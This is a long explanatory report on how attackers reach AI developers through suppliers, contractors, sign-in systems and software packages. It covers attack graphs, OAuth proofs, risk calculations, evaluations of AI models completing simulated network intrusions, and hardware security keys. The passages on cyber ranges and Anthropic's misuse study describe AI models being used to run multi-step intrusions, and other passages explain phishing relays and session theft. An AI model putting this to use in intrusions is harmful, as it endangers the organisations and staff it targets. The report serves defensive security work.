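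Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes what may be the same incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and the security blog ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) both summarise the report. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at companies that label data for it had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. The flaw gave them an API key, a password that software uses to send requests to a model. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of the tip. The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the company's core networks.

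The risk report matches the press reports on the month, the model and the involvement of contractors, but not quite on the method. It describes an exploited flaw and a key, while the press describes a guessed address. An intruder might have needed all three, but neither summary connects the two cases, and there may have been two separate groups.

The same report disclosed a bigger problem that involved no break-in. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters. It had also switched off the record of what they would have caught, which is probably why the problem lasted so long.

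Suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. The Next Web quotes an admission in the report that many suppliers' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic later used another model to review the old conversations, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from contractors whose job was to test the models with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

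Most of these contractors' accounts were not privileged, but an outsider who took over one, or got hired, could have used a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not included these platforms as a source of risk, which helps explain how so many people had unusual access that no one was checking.

### Support files and customer lists

Some suppliers hold no permissions and run no code at the developer, but they keep records that help an attacker get in later.

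The standard example is the 2023 breach of Okta, which many businesses use as their identity provider. An intruder used a stolen login to read files in Okta's customer support system. Customers had uploaded recordings of their browser traffic so that Okta could diagnose problems, and some recordings contained session tokens that still worked. The intruder used these tokens to take over sessions at five customers. Two of them, 1Password and BeyondTrust, noticed something wrong before Okta found the breach. Okta later said the intruder had also copied the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system.

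The session tokens were the urgent problem, but they expire and companies can revoke them, whereas most people keep the same work email address for years.

OpenAI lost user data in November 2025 through Mixpanel, an outside analytics company it used to see how people used the website for its developer products. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported records that included names, email addresses, rough locations, browser types and organisation numbers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attacker took no passwords, keys, session tokens or conversations. Mixpanel noticed the attack on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published its account the next day. In December, OpenAI clarified that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected. By then it had stopped using Mixpanel and begun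 wider reviews of its other suppliers.

These were records about OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of its own staff were among them. Such records can put staff accounts at risk through phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get login details. OpenAI warned the affected people about this. For example, an engineer might get an email about a billing problem with their team's developer account that gives the correct organisation number and browser. Strangers shouldn't have these details, so the engineer is more likely to follow the link and log in on a fake page.

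The same details can also help an attacker trick a help desk. Staff at one AI developer may also be customers of another, so a list stolen from one company can include useful targets at others. Companies that use Claude drew a similar conclusion after the Cathedral intrusion. An employee at a Korean IT services firm told iNews24 that businesses should check how well they detect suspicious emails.

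No one has publicly tied a later break-in at an AI developer to the Mixpanel data. That is only weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because victims usually can't tell where a phisher got their email address.

### What the routes have in common

| What the attacker took or used | Incident | What it opened | What the companies say stayed out of reach | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
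| An app's tokens | Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | An employee's Google account, internal systems, some customers' keys | Vercel's published packages | Context.ai noticed its own intruder but missed the stolen tokens; Vercel has not explained |
| A package maintainer's account | Axios and OpenAI, March 2026 | An automated job that signs Mac applications | User data and, probably, the certificate | Not explained |
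| A tampered package | TanStack and OpenAI, May 2026 | Two employees' devices, credentials in code repositories | User data and production systems | OpenAI, which has not explained how |
| Flaws in business software | Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Sales, human resources and IT systems | Code, weights and customers' conversations | Anthropic's monitoring, two days after entry |
| An API key from a contractor platform | Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | Weights, customer data and core networks | An outsider |
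| Support files | Okta, 2023 | Sessions at five customers | Okta's main login service | Okta's customers |
| Analytics records | Mixpanel and OpenAI, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and account details | Passwords, keys and conversations | Mixpanel |

Most of these attacks either used stolen credentials to get in or stole credentials, which is partly why they were hard to spot. It also means that a developer's own flaws were often irrelevant. For example, OpenAI could have run the compromised version of Axios even if its own code had been perfect.

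In several cases the affected company learned of the problem from someone else. Anthropic learned about its contractors from a tip, and Mixpanel told OpenAI about its own incident. The Cathedral intrusion is the clearest exception, though monitoring caught only some of the activity.

None of the companies reports that an attacker reached model weights, but the TanStack malware and Hacktron's researchers both reached OpenAI's internal code repositories. Infobae explains the lack of reports about weights by dividing each AI developer into two parts. One builds models behind strong defences, and the other pays salaries and sells subscriptions using ordinary business software. Intruders keep getting into the second part. This explanation is partly right, but the division is less clean than Infobae suggests, because OpenAI's code repositories belong to the part that builds models.

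The package attackers spread their malware widely and collected whatever credentials turned up. Hacktron and Cathedral were looking for proof that they could get in, and the people who found Mythos Preview reportedly wanted to try it out. As far as the public accounts show, none of them spent weeks trying to reach the weights, so these incidents so far are a poor guide to how likely such an attempt would be to succeed.

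## How are attacks that chain several weaknesses modelled?

Security teams can't wait for a serious attack on a developer's model weights to show which defences would fail, so they diagram the routes an attacker might take and look for steps that many routes share. The diagrams are fairly simple, but knowing what to include is much harder, and the numbers people attach to them can be badly misleading.

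### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. Suppose the goal is to read a developer's internal code through an engineer's account. The recent incidents suggest at least three branches:

- Sign-in: the attacker controls a service that accepts staff logins, and an engineer has signed in there, and a token issued for that service works elsewhere.
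- Connected app: the attacker breaches the app's supplier, and an engineer has connected the app, and the app's permissions cover code.
- Software package: the attacker tampers with a package, and an engineer's laptop installs it, and the laptop holds a login that opens the code.

The branches are joined by an OR, because completing any one of them is enough for the attack to succeed. The conditions within a branch are joined by an AND, because the attacker needs all of them. A defender can therefore close a branch by removing one condition, but has to close every branch to stop the attack. With three conditions in each of three branches, there are 27 ways to pick one from each, and some are much more practical than others. For example, forbidding engineers to install packages would close the third branch, but it would also stop most of their work.

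An attack graph starts from the attacker's initial position. Each point is a state, defined by what the attacker controls so far, and each arrow is a step to another state. Hacktron's attack on OpenAI has four states: outside the company, in control of the forum, in control of an employee's ChatGPT account, and able to propose changes to the internal repository. The second step works only if an employee has signed in to the forum and the sign-in flaw exists. The third works only if that employee has connected Codex to GitHub.

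The shortest path through a graph is the one with the fewest steps or, if each arrow has a cost, the cheapest one. Analysts who have probabilities instead can multiply them along each path, assuming that the steps don't affect one another. The path with the fewest steps isn't always the likeliest. Three steps that each succeed half the time give the attacker a 12.5% chance, while two steps at 30% each give 9%. (To find the likeliest path, software replaces each probability with the negative of its logarithm. This turns multiplication into addition, so an ordinary route-finding method works.)

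The defender's problem is to find the smallest set of steps whose removal disconnects the attacker from the target, which analysts call a minimum cut. If no step has AND conditions, the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of routes that share no steps with each other. For example, if fifty suppliers lead to staff accounts but every route uses the same sign-in flaw, the minimum cut is one step. AND conditions make the minimum cut much harder to compute in a large network, so a team may have to settle for a good cut that isn't provably the smallest.

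### Why scoring each flaw alone misses chains

Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to help decide what to repair first. It rates a flaw from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much harm that does. Discourse's advisory rated the image flaw 8.8. A reader would have learned that the forum was in serious danger, but not that the forum was two steps from OpenAI's code, because the people who scored the flaw couldn't be expected to know how each customer had set up its logins.

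The last step in that chain would not get a CVSS score. CVSS rates flaws, and the permission Codex used, which an employee had given it, worked as intended.

Fixing flaws in order of score can also put repairs in the wrong order. A flaw rated 9.8 on an isolated test machine would be fixed first, even though it may give an attacker no way to reach other systems. A flaw rated 5 in an identity provider would wait, even though it may open a path from dozens of suppliers to privileged accounts. The scoring guidance lets analysts rate a known chain as a whole, and companies can adjust a score to their own circumstances, but someone has to notice the chain first.

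### Identity graphs

An identity graph is an attack graph made up of permissions. Its points are people, groups, devices and applications, and its arrows show relationships such as "can reset the login of", "belongs to" or "can act for". For example, a technician at an outside help desk can register a new phone for an engineer, the engineer can add members to a group, and the group can open a repository. Whoever controls the technician's account can therefore reach the code in three steps. A scan for flaws would miss this path because none of these permissions is a flaw.

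These graphs are best established for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. The Stack reports that the US National Security Agency has pointed organisations to BloodHound, a free tool that maps such paths, because an attacker who controls Active Directory gains access to everything it manages. The advice accompanied guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand on 17 common techniques for attacking the system.

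A directory is a convenient source because it already records who belongs to which group, but most of the connections that mattered in the recent incidents were recorded elsewhere. A Vercel employee's link to Context.ai was a permission on a Google account, and OpenAI employees had linked ChatGPT accounts to GitHub. To include such connections, a developer would have to collect records from every service its staff use, including services it doesn't know about.

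### ATT&CK as a vocabulary for steps

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. It groups the methods by tactic (the purpose of a step) and technique (how the step is done). For instance, "Lateral Movement" is the tactic of getting from one system to another inside a network, and "Valid Accounts" is the technique of using somebody's genuine login. Using these shared names, two teams can compare their graphs and look up which steps real attackers have taken.

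The catalogue does not show how one step leads to another at any particular company. An analyst can label a step "Valid Accounts", but still has to find out what the account gives access to.

Some researchers use ATT&CK to estimate the probability of attack scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to split a scenario into steps, give each step a probability and combine them. They cite work by SaferAI, which employs one of them, that applies this method to the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. They think the method has a reasonable basis there because ATT&CK supplies the steps and decades of records on past attacks inform the estimates. There is much less historical data on attacks against AI developers' staff accounts.

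### Anthropic's six attack vectors

AI developers rarely publish their threat models, but Anthropic published an outline of its own with its 2025 security measures. The outline lists six attack vectors. Four are ways to gain access: compromised employee devices, supply-chain attacks, physical attacks (including coercing staff), and attacks on cloud-hosted systems. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains more, and the sixth is getting the data out.

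As a tree, this is roughly an OR over the first four, combined by an AND with the fifth and sixth. An attacker who takes over an account that already has access to weights can skip the fifth. Nobody can steal a copy of the weights without the sixth, so it is the natural one to block when the company can't be sure of blocking every way in.

The TanStack malware that reached OpenAI would fit Anthropic's supply-chain vector well, but Hacktron's route fits less neatly. The outline names third-party services only under the sixth vector, as a way to carry stolen data out. A supplier that only accepts staff logins is easy to overlook in a list like this, although Anthropic may well cover it in more detailed internal work. The company says it checked its threat models with outside partners and simulated attacks.

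The outline also deliberately leaves out some attackers. The security standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack broadly. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance through novel attack chains, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build such chains from previously unknown flaws. Anthropic reasoned that the model in question should not make these attackers much more dangerous than they already were. That may be right, but it concerns what they could do with the model and is no evidence of how many groups can build a new chain. Hacktron's three researchers built one, though it is not known to reach the weights, so the estimate of ten looks harder to defend than it did in 2025.

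### What formal analysis proves about sign-in

A key question when modelling attacks across a graph of suppliers is whether an attacker who controls one relying service can log in to another as the same user. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) answered this for OAuth with a proof in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*. They built a mathematical model of the web, with browsers, servers, cookies and redirects, and analysed the protocol in it.

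The attacker in their model keeps every message that reaches it and can send anything it can work out from those messages. It can't break encryption, so it can read an encrypted message only if it has the right key. But it can take over any relying service, identity provider or browser at any time, which then behaves like the attacker. A hijacked forum counts as a corrupt relying service, whether the hijacker got in through a picture or a bribe.

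Fett and colleagues define three properties, of which authentication is the most relevant here. Authentication holds if an attacker can log in as a user at an honest relying service only when the identity provider, the user's browser, or a service that the user trusted with their password is corrupt. An ordinary relying service never receives the password, so if authentication holds, an attacker who controls the forum can't use that control to log in to the issue tracker as an engineer. Authorization similarly protects data at the identity provider. Session integrity means that users are logged in only when they asked to be, and under the identity they chose.

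OAuth as it stood in 2016 did not have these properties. The attempt at a proof uncovered four flaws, all of which also affected OpenID Connect:

| Flaw | What could go wrong | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong type of redirect | The user's browser passes their password on to the service they are logging in to | Require the one type of redirect that reliably drops the login form |
| Confusion between providers | A service sends a user's proof of login to a hostile identity provider | Make each provider name itself in its reply, and make the service check |
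| Leaked session value | An attacker learns a value that protects a login, and logs the user in under the attacker's name | Accept the value only once, and limit what browsers pass to other sites |
| No record of the user's choice | A service accepts a reply from the wrong provider and logs the user in under the attacker's name | Record which provider the user chose |

The first two are the serious ones because they let an attacker impersonate users or read their data. The researchers confirmed the flaws in real software and reported them to the standards' maintainers, who agreed that changes were needed.

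With the repairs in place, Fett and colleagues proved all three properties for any finite number of services, providers and browsers. For session integrity, they had to assume a weaker attacker who can't tamper with network traffic, because an attacker with that ability could always force a login by planting cookies. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2017) then did the same for OpenID Connect in *The Web SSO Standard OpenID Connect*. They documented new variants of known attacks and proved that their guidelines for developers are enough to secure the protocol in the model.

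A proof covers every attack possible in the model, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas an attack graph contains only the steps that somebody has added. But the proof applies to the standard, not to any company's implementation of it. The proof also assumes that honest services follow a list of precautions. For example, a service that uses an access token to log somebody in must check that the provider issued the token for that service. Without this check, a form of audience restriction, a malicious service could impersonate its own visitors at other services. Honest services must also keep untrusted outside scripts off their pages, which many websites don't do.

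The OAuth model also leaves out limited permissions, which matter in the OpenAI case because OpenAI said it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens. Fett and colleagues assume that each service always gets full access to the user's data at the provider. If OpenAI's tokens were meant for the forum but carried too much permission, an attacker who took over the forum would, in the model, gain only the access the forum was already entitled to. That would violate none of the proved properties, so OpenAI could have followed every guideline in the 2016 paper and still had the flaw. If instead some other service failed to check whom a token was for, following the guidelines would have prevented the flaw. It isn't clear from the public accounts which of these happened. The model also omits token expiry and revocation, so it can't show how much either would have helped.

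### Fifty services behind one sign-in system

This example uses invented starting numbers. A developer uses fifty outside services that share one identity system. Each service has a 10% chance of being breached in a given year and a 50% chance that a privileged user has signed in there. There is a 20% chance that the identity system has a flaw that lets one service's token open others.

A service is useful to the attacker only if it is breached and a privileged user has signed in, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The chance that none of the fifty is useful is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, so the chance that at least one is useful is about 92.3%. The attacker also needs the shared flaw:

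yearly risk = 0.2 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 18.5%

An alternative calculation assumes that the fifty chains are independent. Each supplier gives the attacker one chain, which works with a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. The chance that at least one works would then be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%.

The 39.5% figure is more than twice the right answer. All fifty chains depend on the same identity system, so the flaw exists for all of them or for none, but the calculation treats it as a separate chance for each supplier. There is an 80% chance that the flaw doesn't exist, in which case no chain works however many suppliers are breached, so the true risk can't exceed 20%. This mistake is easy to make with an attack tree because the same flaw appears in fifty branches.

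| Change | Correct yearly risk | Risk if the chains were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.5% | 39.5% |
| Halve every supplier's chance of a breach | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Halve the chance of the shared flaw | 9.2% | 22.2% |
| Double every supplier's chance of a breach | 19.9% | 63.6% |

The wrong method is also misleading about what to fix, because it makes halving the chance of the shared flaw look as good as halving the chance of supplier breaches. The first removes half the risk, and the second removes less than a quarter. Removing half the risk by improving suppliers alone would require all fifty to cut their yearly breach chance from 10% to about 2.5%. The developer has little control over that, but it can repair its own identity system, as a later section describes.

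This ranking doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Halving the chance of the flaw always halves the risk, but with more than one supplier, halving the chance of supplier breaches cuts it by less than half. Breaches can overlap, and in a year when three useful suppliers are breached, preventing one of those breaches makes no difference. The gap is smaller when there are few suppliers. With ten services, the risk starts at 8.0% and falls to 4.5% with safer suppliers or 4.0% with a less likely flaw, so a small company might sensibly choose whichever is cheaper.

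The same mistake can occur when estimating risk over several years. If the flaw goes unnoticed for three years, the risk over the whole period is about 20%. Treating the years as independent would give about 46%, which is too high because a flaw that was absent in the first year is usually still absent in the second.

The example also assumes that suppliers are breached independently, which is doubtful when many of them use the same image library. In the most extreme case, either all fifty are breached in the same year or none is. The yearly risk would then drop to 2%, but in a year with breaches, about 25 useful services would be compromised at once.

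### Where the models fail

A graph can't include a flaw that nobody knows about. Before July 2026, a graph of OpenAI's systems might well have shown no arrow from the forum to staff accounts. Modellers can partly address this by drawing arrows for controls that ought to hold, assuming that each fails in turn, and seeing how far the attacker gets. This is tedious for a large company, but nobody has to predict the actual flaw.

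Missing connections are probably more common than missing flaws. Context.ai would have been absent from any graph based on Vercel's contracts. Carlucci and colleagues similarly argue that fault trees, which engineers use to trace accidents back to broken parts, miss dangers that arise when parts that haven't failed interact. Codex's link to GitHub is an example of such an interaction. Their paper is about losing control of AI systems, not theft, but attack trees have much the same structure as fault trees.

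The probabilities are the weakest part of the model. No records exist for estimating the example's 20% chance of a shared flaw. If that chance were 5%, the yearly risk would be 4.6%, and if it were 40%, the yearly risk would be 36.9%, so the total means very little on its own. The comparison between repairs is more useful because it holds under these changes.

Attackers also react to defences, which fixed probabilities don't capture. Anthropic says Cathedral turned to the company's business software only after failing to break Anthropic's own software. If a developer closes the most likely route, the attackers who would have used it may try the next one, making that route more dangerous than the graph suggested. So repairs that together cut off every route to the target are worth more than the same number spread over the graph.

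### How AI changes the attacker's costs

Apart from Hacktron's AI bill of under $3,000, most evidence on how AI changes the cost of building an attack chain comes from tests on simulated networks and from what AI companies see their users attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks whose weaknesses form a sequence, so that a model has to complete a whole attack. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

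In a long attack chain, a small gain in reliability at each step can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, which they surely weren't, a model that finished 30% of the time would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at each step. Raising that chance to 99% would let it finish about 72% of the time.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a jump of this kind on a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, single sign-on and a dedicated computer for administrators. SpecterOps, where a co-creator of BloodHound works, helped build the range, and its builders did not plant a route to the target. The models started without any login and had to gain administrative control of the research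 section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

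Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored logins because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI calls this a position of assumed compromise, so the result covers only what an attacker can do once inside.

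For staff accounts at AI developers, the largest gap is probably that Zero Energy had no cloud identity provider, no outside services and no real users. The test did not include the step from a supplier to a staff account, which did the most damage in the OpenAI case. On the other hand, AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

Tests on real software and hardware give more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

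For Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK. They also scored each account's risk based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

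Most of these users wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware, which 560 of them did. Only 54 used the model for lateral movement, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The number of techniques a user employed was a poor guide to risk. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 got the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users did. It differed from them in using software that let Claude carry out one stage of the attack after another and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no category for this, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

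This study's percentages are limited evidence of a trend, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts that they had enough detail to classify, which are not a random sample even of the users Anthropic caught. They say better detection may explain part of the rise. The score is also Anthropic's own, and it adds its components instead of multiplying them so that a worrying account still stands out when one component is zero. It can rank accounts for attention, but it can't serve as a probability in an attack graph.

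Later cases do show attackers completing whole chains quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. It also describes a group that breached one software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. These are the company's most notable cases, not typical ones, but they suggest that a defender may have only hours to stop an attack after its first step.

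Attackers may soon be able to do this without an AI company's permission. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027. He also cautions that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

If attacks became easier and every supplier's chance of a breach doubled in the fifty-service example, the yearly risk would rise only from 18.5% to 19.9%, because at least one useful supplier was already likely to be breached. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about the shared flaw. AI can also help people look for that flaw, and the developer has an advantage because it can search its own identity system with full access to the code.

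## What do hardware security keys stop, and what do they leave open?

A hardware security key protects the login itself. An attacker who knows an engineer's password and has lured the engineer to a convincing fake login page still can't log in without the key. Anthropic lists hardware keys among the access controls that protect its model weights. But many of the supplier attacks relied on existing logins or permissions already granted, which a key does much less to protect.

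### How a login with a key works

Most keys follow FIDO2, a set of open standards. Browsers communicate with them through WebAuthn, whose current version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). Much of the design comes from an earlier Google project, which *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, describes in detail.

An engineer registers a key once with the identity provider:

1. The provider sends the engineer's browser a random number, called a challenge.
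2. The browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the site's address.
3. The engineer touches the key, which creates a key pair for that site. The private key makes signatures and never leaves the device. The public key can check those signatures but can't make them.
4. The device sends back the public key. It can add an attestation, a signed statement of what kind of device it is.
5. The provider stores the public key with the engineer's account.

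Each later login goes like this:

1. The provider sends a new challenge.
2. The browser records the challenge and the address of the page that is asking, and sends a digest of that record to the key.
3. The key looks for a private key that it created for this site. If it has none, it refuses.
4. The engineer touches the key, and often enters a PIN too. The key signs the digest, the site's identity and a counter that goes up with every use.
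5. The provider checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.
6. The provider issues a token, and the login is over.

The counter helps detect copied keys, because a number lower than the last one is a sign that two devices are using the same private key. A thief who breaks into the provider's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

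Suppose an attacker sends the engineer to a copy of the login page whose address differs from the real one by one letter. The engineer types in a password and a six-digit code from a phone app. The fake page forwards both to the real provider within seconds, and the provider logs the attacker in because the code carries no record of the page where it was typed. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore does not count any method that requires people to enter a code by hand as phishing-resistant.

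If the engineer uses a security key, the fake page can forward the real provider's challenge, but the browser reports the fake address. The security key holds no private key for that address, so it doesn't sign. If a faulty key signed anyway, the signature would cover the fake address and the provider would reject it. The attacker couldn't correct the address without invalidating the signature. This protection doesn't depend on the engineer noticing the wrong letter, which matters because Lang and colleagues assume that most users will fall for a good fake.

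A security key's address check can allow more sites than the login page. According to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, a site can register keys for its own address or for the broader domain it belongs to, and can publish a list of other domains that may use the same keys. If a developer registers staff keys for its whole domain, a forum that a supplier runs on a subdomain could also request a signature. The signed record would still include the forum's full address, so a provider that accepts only its own login page would refuse it. It is safer to register staff keys for the login page alone and leave suppliers' domains off the list.

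### Codes, prompts and passkeys

| Method | Does a relayed login succeed? | Other main weakness | NIST's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code by text message | Yes | A thief can take over the phone number | Restricted; users must have an alternative |
| Code from an app | Yes | The provider holds a copy of the secret that generates the codes | Allowed, but not phishing-resistant |
| Push prompt on a phone | Yes, if the user approves it | Users may approve a prompt just to stop more from arriving | Tapping "approve" is no longer enough |
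| Passkey synced between devices | No | Someone who takes over the syncing account may get a copy | Allowed up to the middle of three security levels |
| Key bound to one device | No | The user can lose it | Required at the highest level |

Attackers who already have a password can send repeated login prompts until the account's owner gets tired and approves one. NIST therefore requires the user to copy a code from one screen to the other, which makes accidental approval less likely. This doesn't stop an attacker who relays the login through a fake page, because the page can show the user the code to copy.

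A passkey is a FIDO2 key pair that replaces or supplements a password. Many phones and password managers copy passkeys between a person's devices through a cloud account. This suits most people because they can lose a phone without losing access to all their accounts. For privileged staff, it also makes the cloud provider another supplier that the developer's security depends on. If an engineer's work passkey syncs through a personal cloud account, the security of the developer's code depends partly on how well that account is protected, which the developer doesn't control.

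Attestation lets a developer exclude such passkeys by accepting only approved key models. Lang and colleagues recommend that manufacturers give a whole batch of devices the same attestation certificate, so that a site can reject a faulty batch but can't track one person across sites. NIST advises US agencies to use attestation for their workforce systems, and it counts contractors as part of that workforce. Attestation doesn't identify who is holding the device, so it can't detect an unauthorized person using a genuine key.

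### How good is the evidence?

The best-known evidence comes from Lang and colleagues at Google, who studied the company's two-year rollout of security keys to more than 50,000 employees. In the period they examined, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none failed with keys. Keys also generated fewer support requests than codes throughout, and Google's support organisation estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. These gains in convenience are good reasons to adopt keys, but the researchers concede that they can't easily measure the security benefit, because it consists of attacks that did not happen.

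Google later told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since early 2017, when keys became compulsory. That record is impressive for such an attractive target, but it is Google's own claim, has no figure for earlier years to compare with, and can't include takeovers that Google never discovered. Google may also have improved other defences during the same period.

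Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied real attacks in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. They collected records of stolen passwords, matched them to logins at Google between February and May 2018, and checked whether the extra proof of identity that Google demanded had kept the hijacker out. The sample contained 300,000 attempts by bots, 50,867 by phishers and 453 by attackers who had singled out their victims.

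| Proof demanded | Phishing attempts blocked | Targeted attempts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code by text message | 96% ± 1% | 76% ± 6% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% ± 7% | Too few cases |
| Prompt on a phone | 99% ± 1% | 90% ± 9% |
| Security key | 100% ± 28% | Two attempts, both blocked |

Prompts stopped more attacks than text-message codes did, possibly because Google's prompts showed the location and device type of each login attempt. For privileged staff, the column for targeted attacks matters most, and text codes failed to stop one in four of those attacks.

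Keys blocked every phishing attempt in the study, but the error margin implies that there were only about a dozen. A method that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of blocking twelve in a row. The study is therefore fairly convincing evidence that codes fail against determined attackers, but much weaker evidence of how often keys fail. The case for keys rests more on their design, which leaves a phisher no code to relay. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) supports that case. It reviews known attacks, adds some new ones, and concludes that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds because successful attacks take substantial effort and resources.

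Newer field data is plentiful but rarely separates keys from other multi-factor methods. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) estimated a 0.0079% risk of compromise for Microsoft business accounts with multi-factor login of any kind and 1.0071% for those without, a reduction of 99.22%. Companies that turn on multi-factor login may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) also reports that multi-factor login can block over 99% of attacks on identities.

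That figure doesn't apply to an AI developer's engineers. According to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*, more than 97% of the identity attacks that Microsoft sees are attacks on passwords. A defence that stopped all of those but missed a third of the other attacks would still block about 99% of the total. An attacker who wants model weights is likely to use one of those other attacks.

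### Three attacks that begin after the login

A key does not protect against a stolen session token, as in the Okta breach. Lang and colleagues distinguish between copying a session, which lets an attacker use the account from any computer at any time, and riding one, which works only while the user is active. A service can block much of what an attacker could do with a copied session by requiring a new touch of the key before sensitive actions. Shorter sessions and sessions tied to one device also help, as the next section explains.

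Hardware keys don't protect access that someone has already delegated to an app. If Trend Micro's account of the Vercel breach is right, a hardware key on the employee's Google account would have made no difference. Keys also can't stop an engineer from approving a malicious app on the genuine site, since that login is real. The AI developer has to limit which apps staff can connect and what those apps can do.

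A hardware key helps a little against malware on the engineer's computer. Malware can't copy a private key out of separate hardware, though it may be able to copy one stored in software on the computer. The required touch also makes it harder for malware to use the key unnoticed. But most keys have no screen, so an engineer can't see what the key is signing, and malware could substitute its own request when the engineer expects a genuine one. Malware can often bypass the key altogether by stealing session tokens already on the computer. Microsoft reports that malware built to steal logins now harvests passwords and tokens at scale. The main defences are to control which programs can run on staff computers and to give administrators a separate machine for their most sensitive work.

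### Enrolment, recovery and the help desk

An attacker who can't copy an engineer's security key may be able to register a new one to the engineer's account. The identity provider then accepts the attacker's key because it is a genuine device with a valid signature and, if the developer requests it, a valid attestation. Protecting a privileged account therefore depends on how strictly the developer controls key enrolment, from an employee's first day onwards.

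W3C describes an employer that posts a preconfigured key to a new employee and sends a temporary PIN separately. An attacker would need both the key and the PIN to sign in. NIST's rules require a key to lock after at most ten wrong PINs in a row, which stops someone who steals only the key from guessing indefinitely.

Adding another key later should require a login with the existing one. NIST's rule is slightly looser. The login must match the strongest level available on the account or the level at which the new device will be used, whichever is lower. That makes sense for the public, but it could let an intruder with a weaker login add a weaker device to an engineer's account. A developer can prevent this by requiring a hardware key login to add any device. NIST also wants the account holder to get a notice by a separate route, with clear instructions for reporting a change they didn't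 make.

Giving everyone two keys prevents many emergencies. Google allotted one per computer, or about two per employee. An engineer who loses one can log in with the other and cancel the missing one without having to convince anyone of their identity. A basic key cost $20 in 2018, so a second one is cheaper than almost any alternative.

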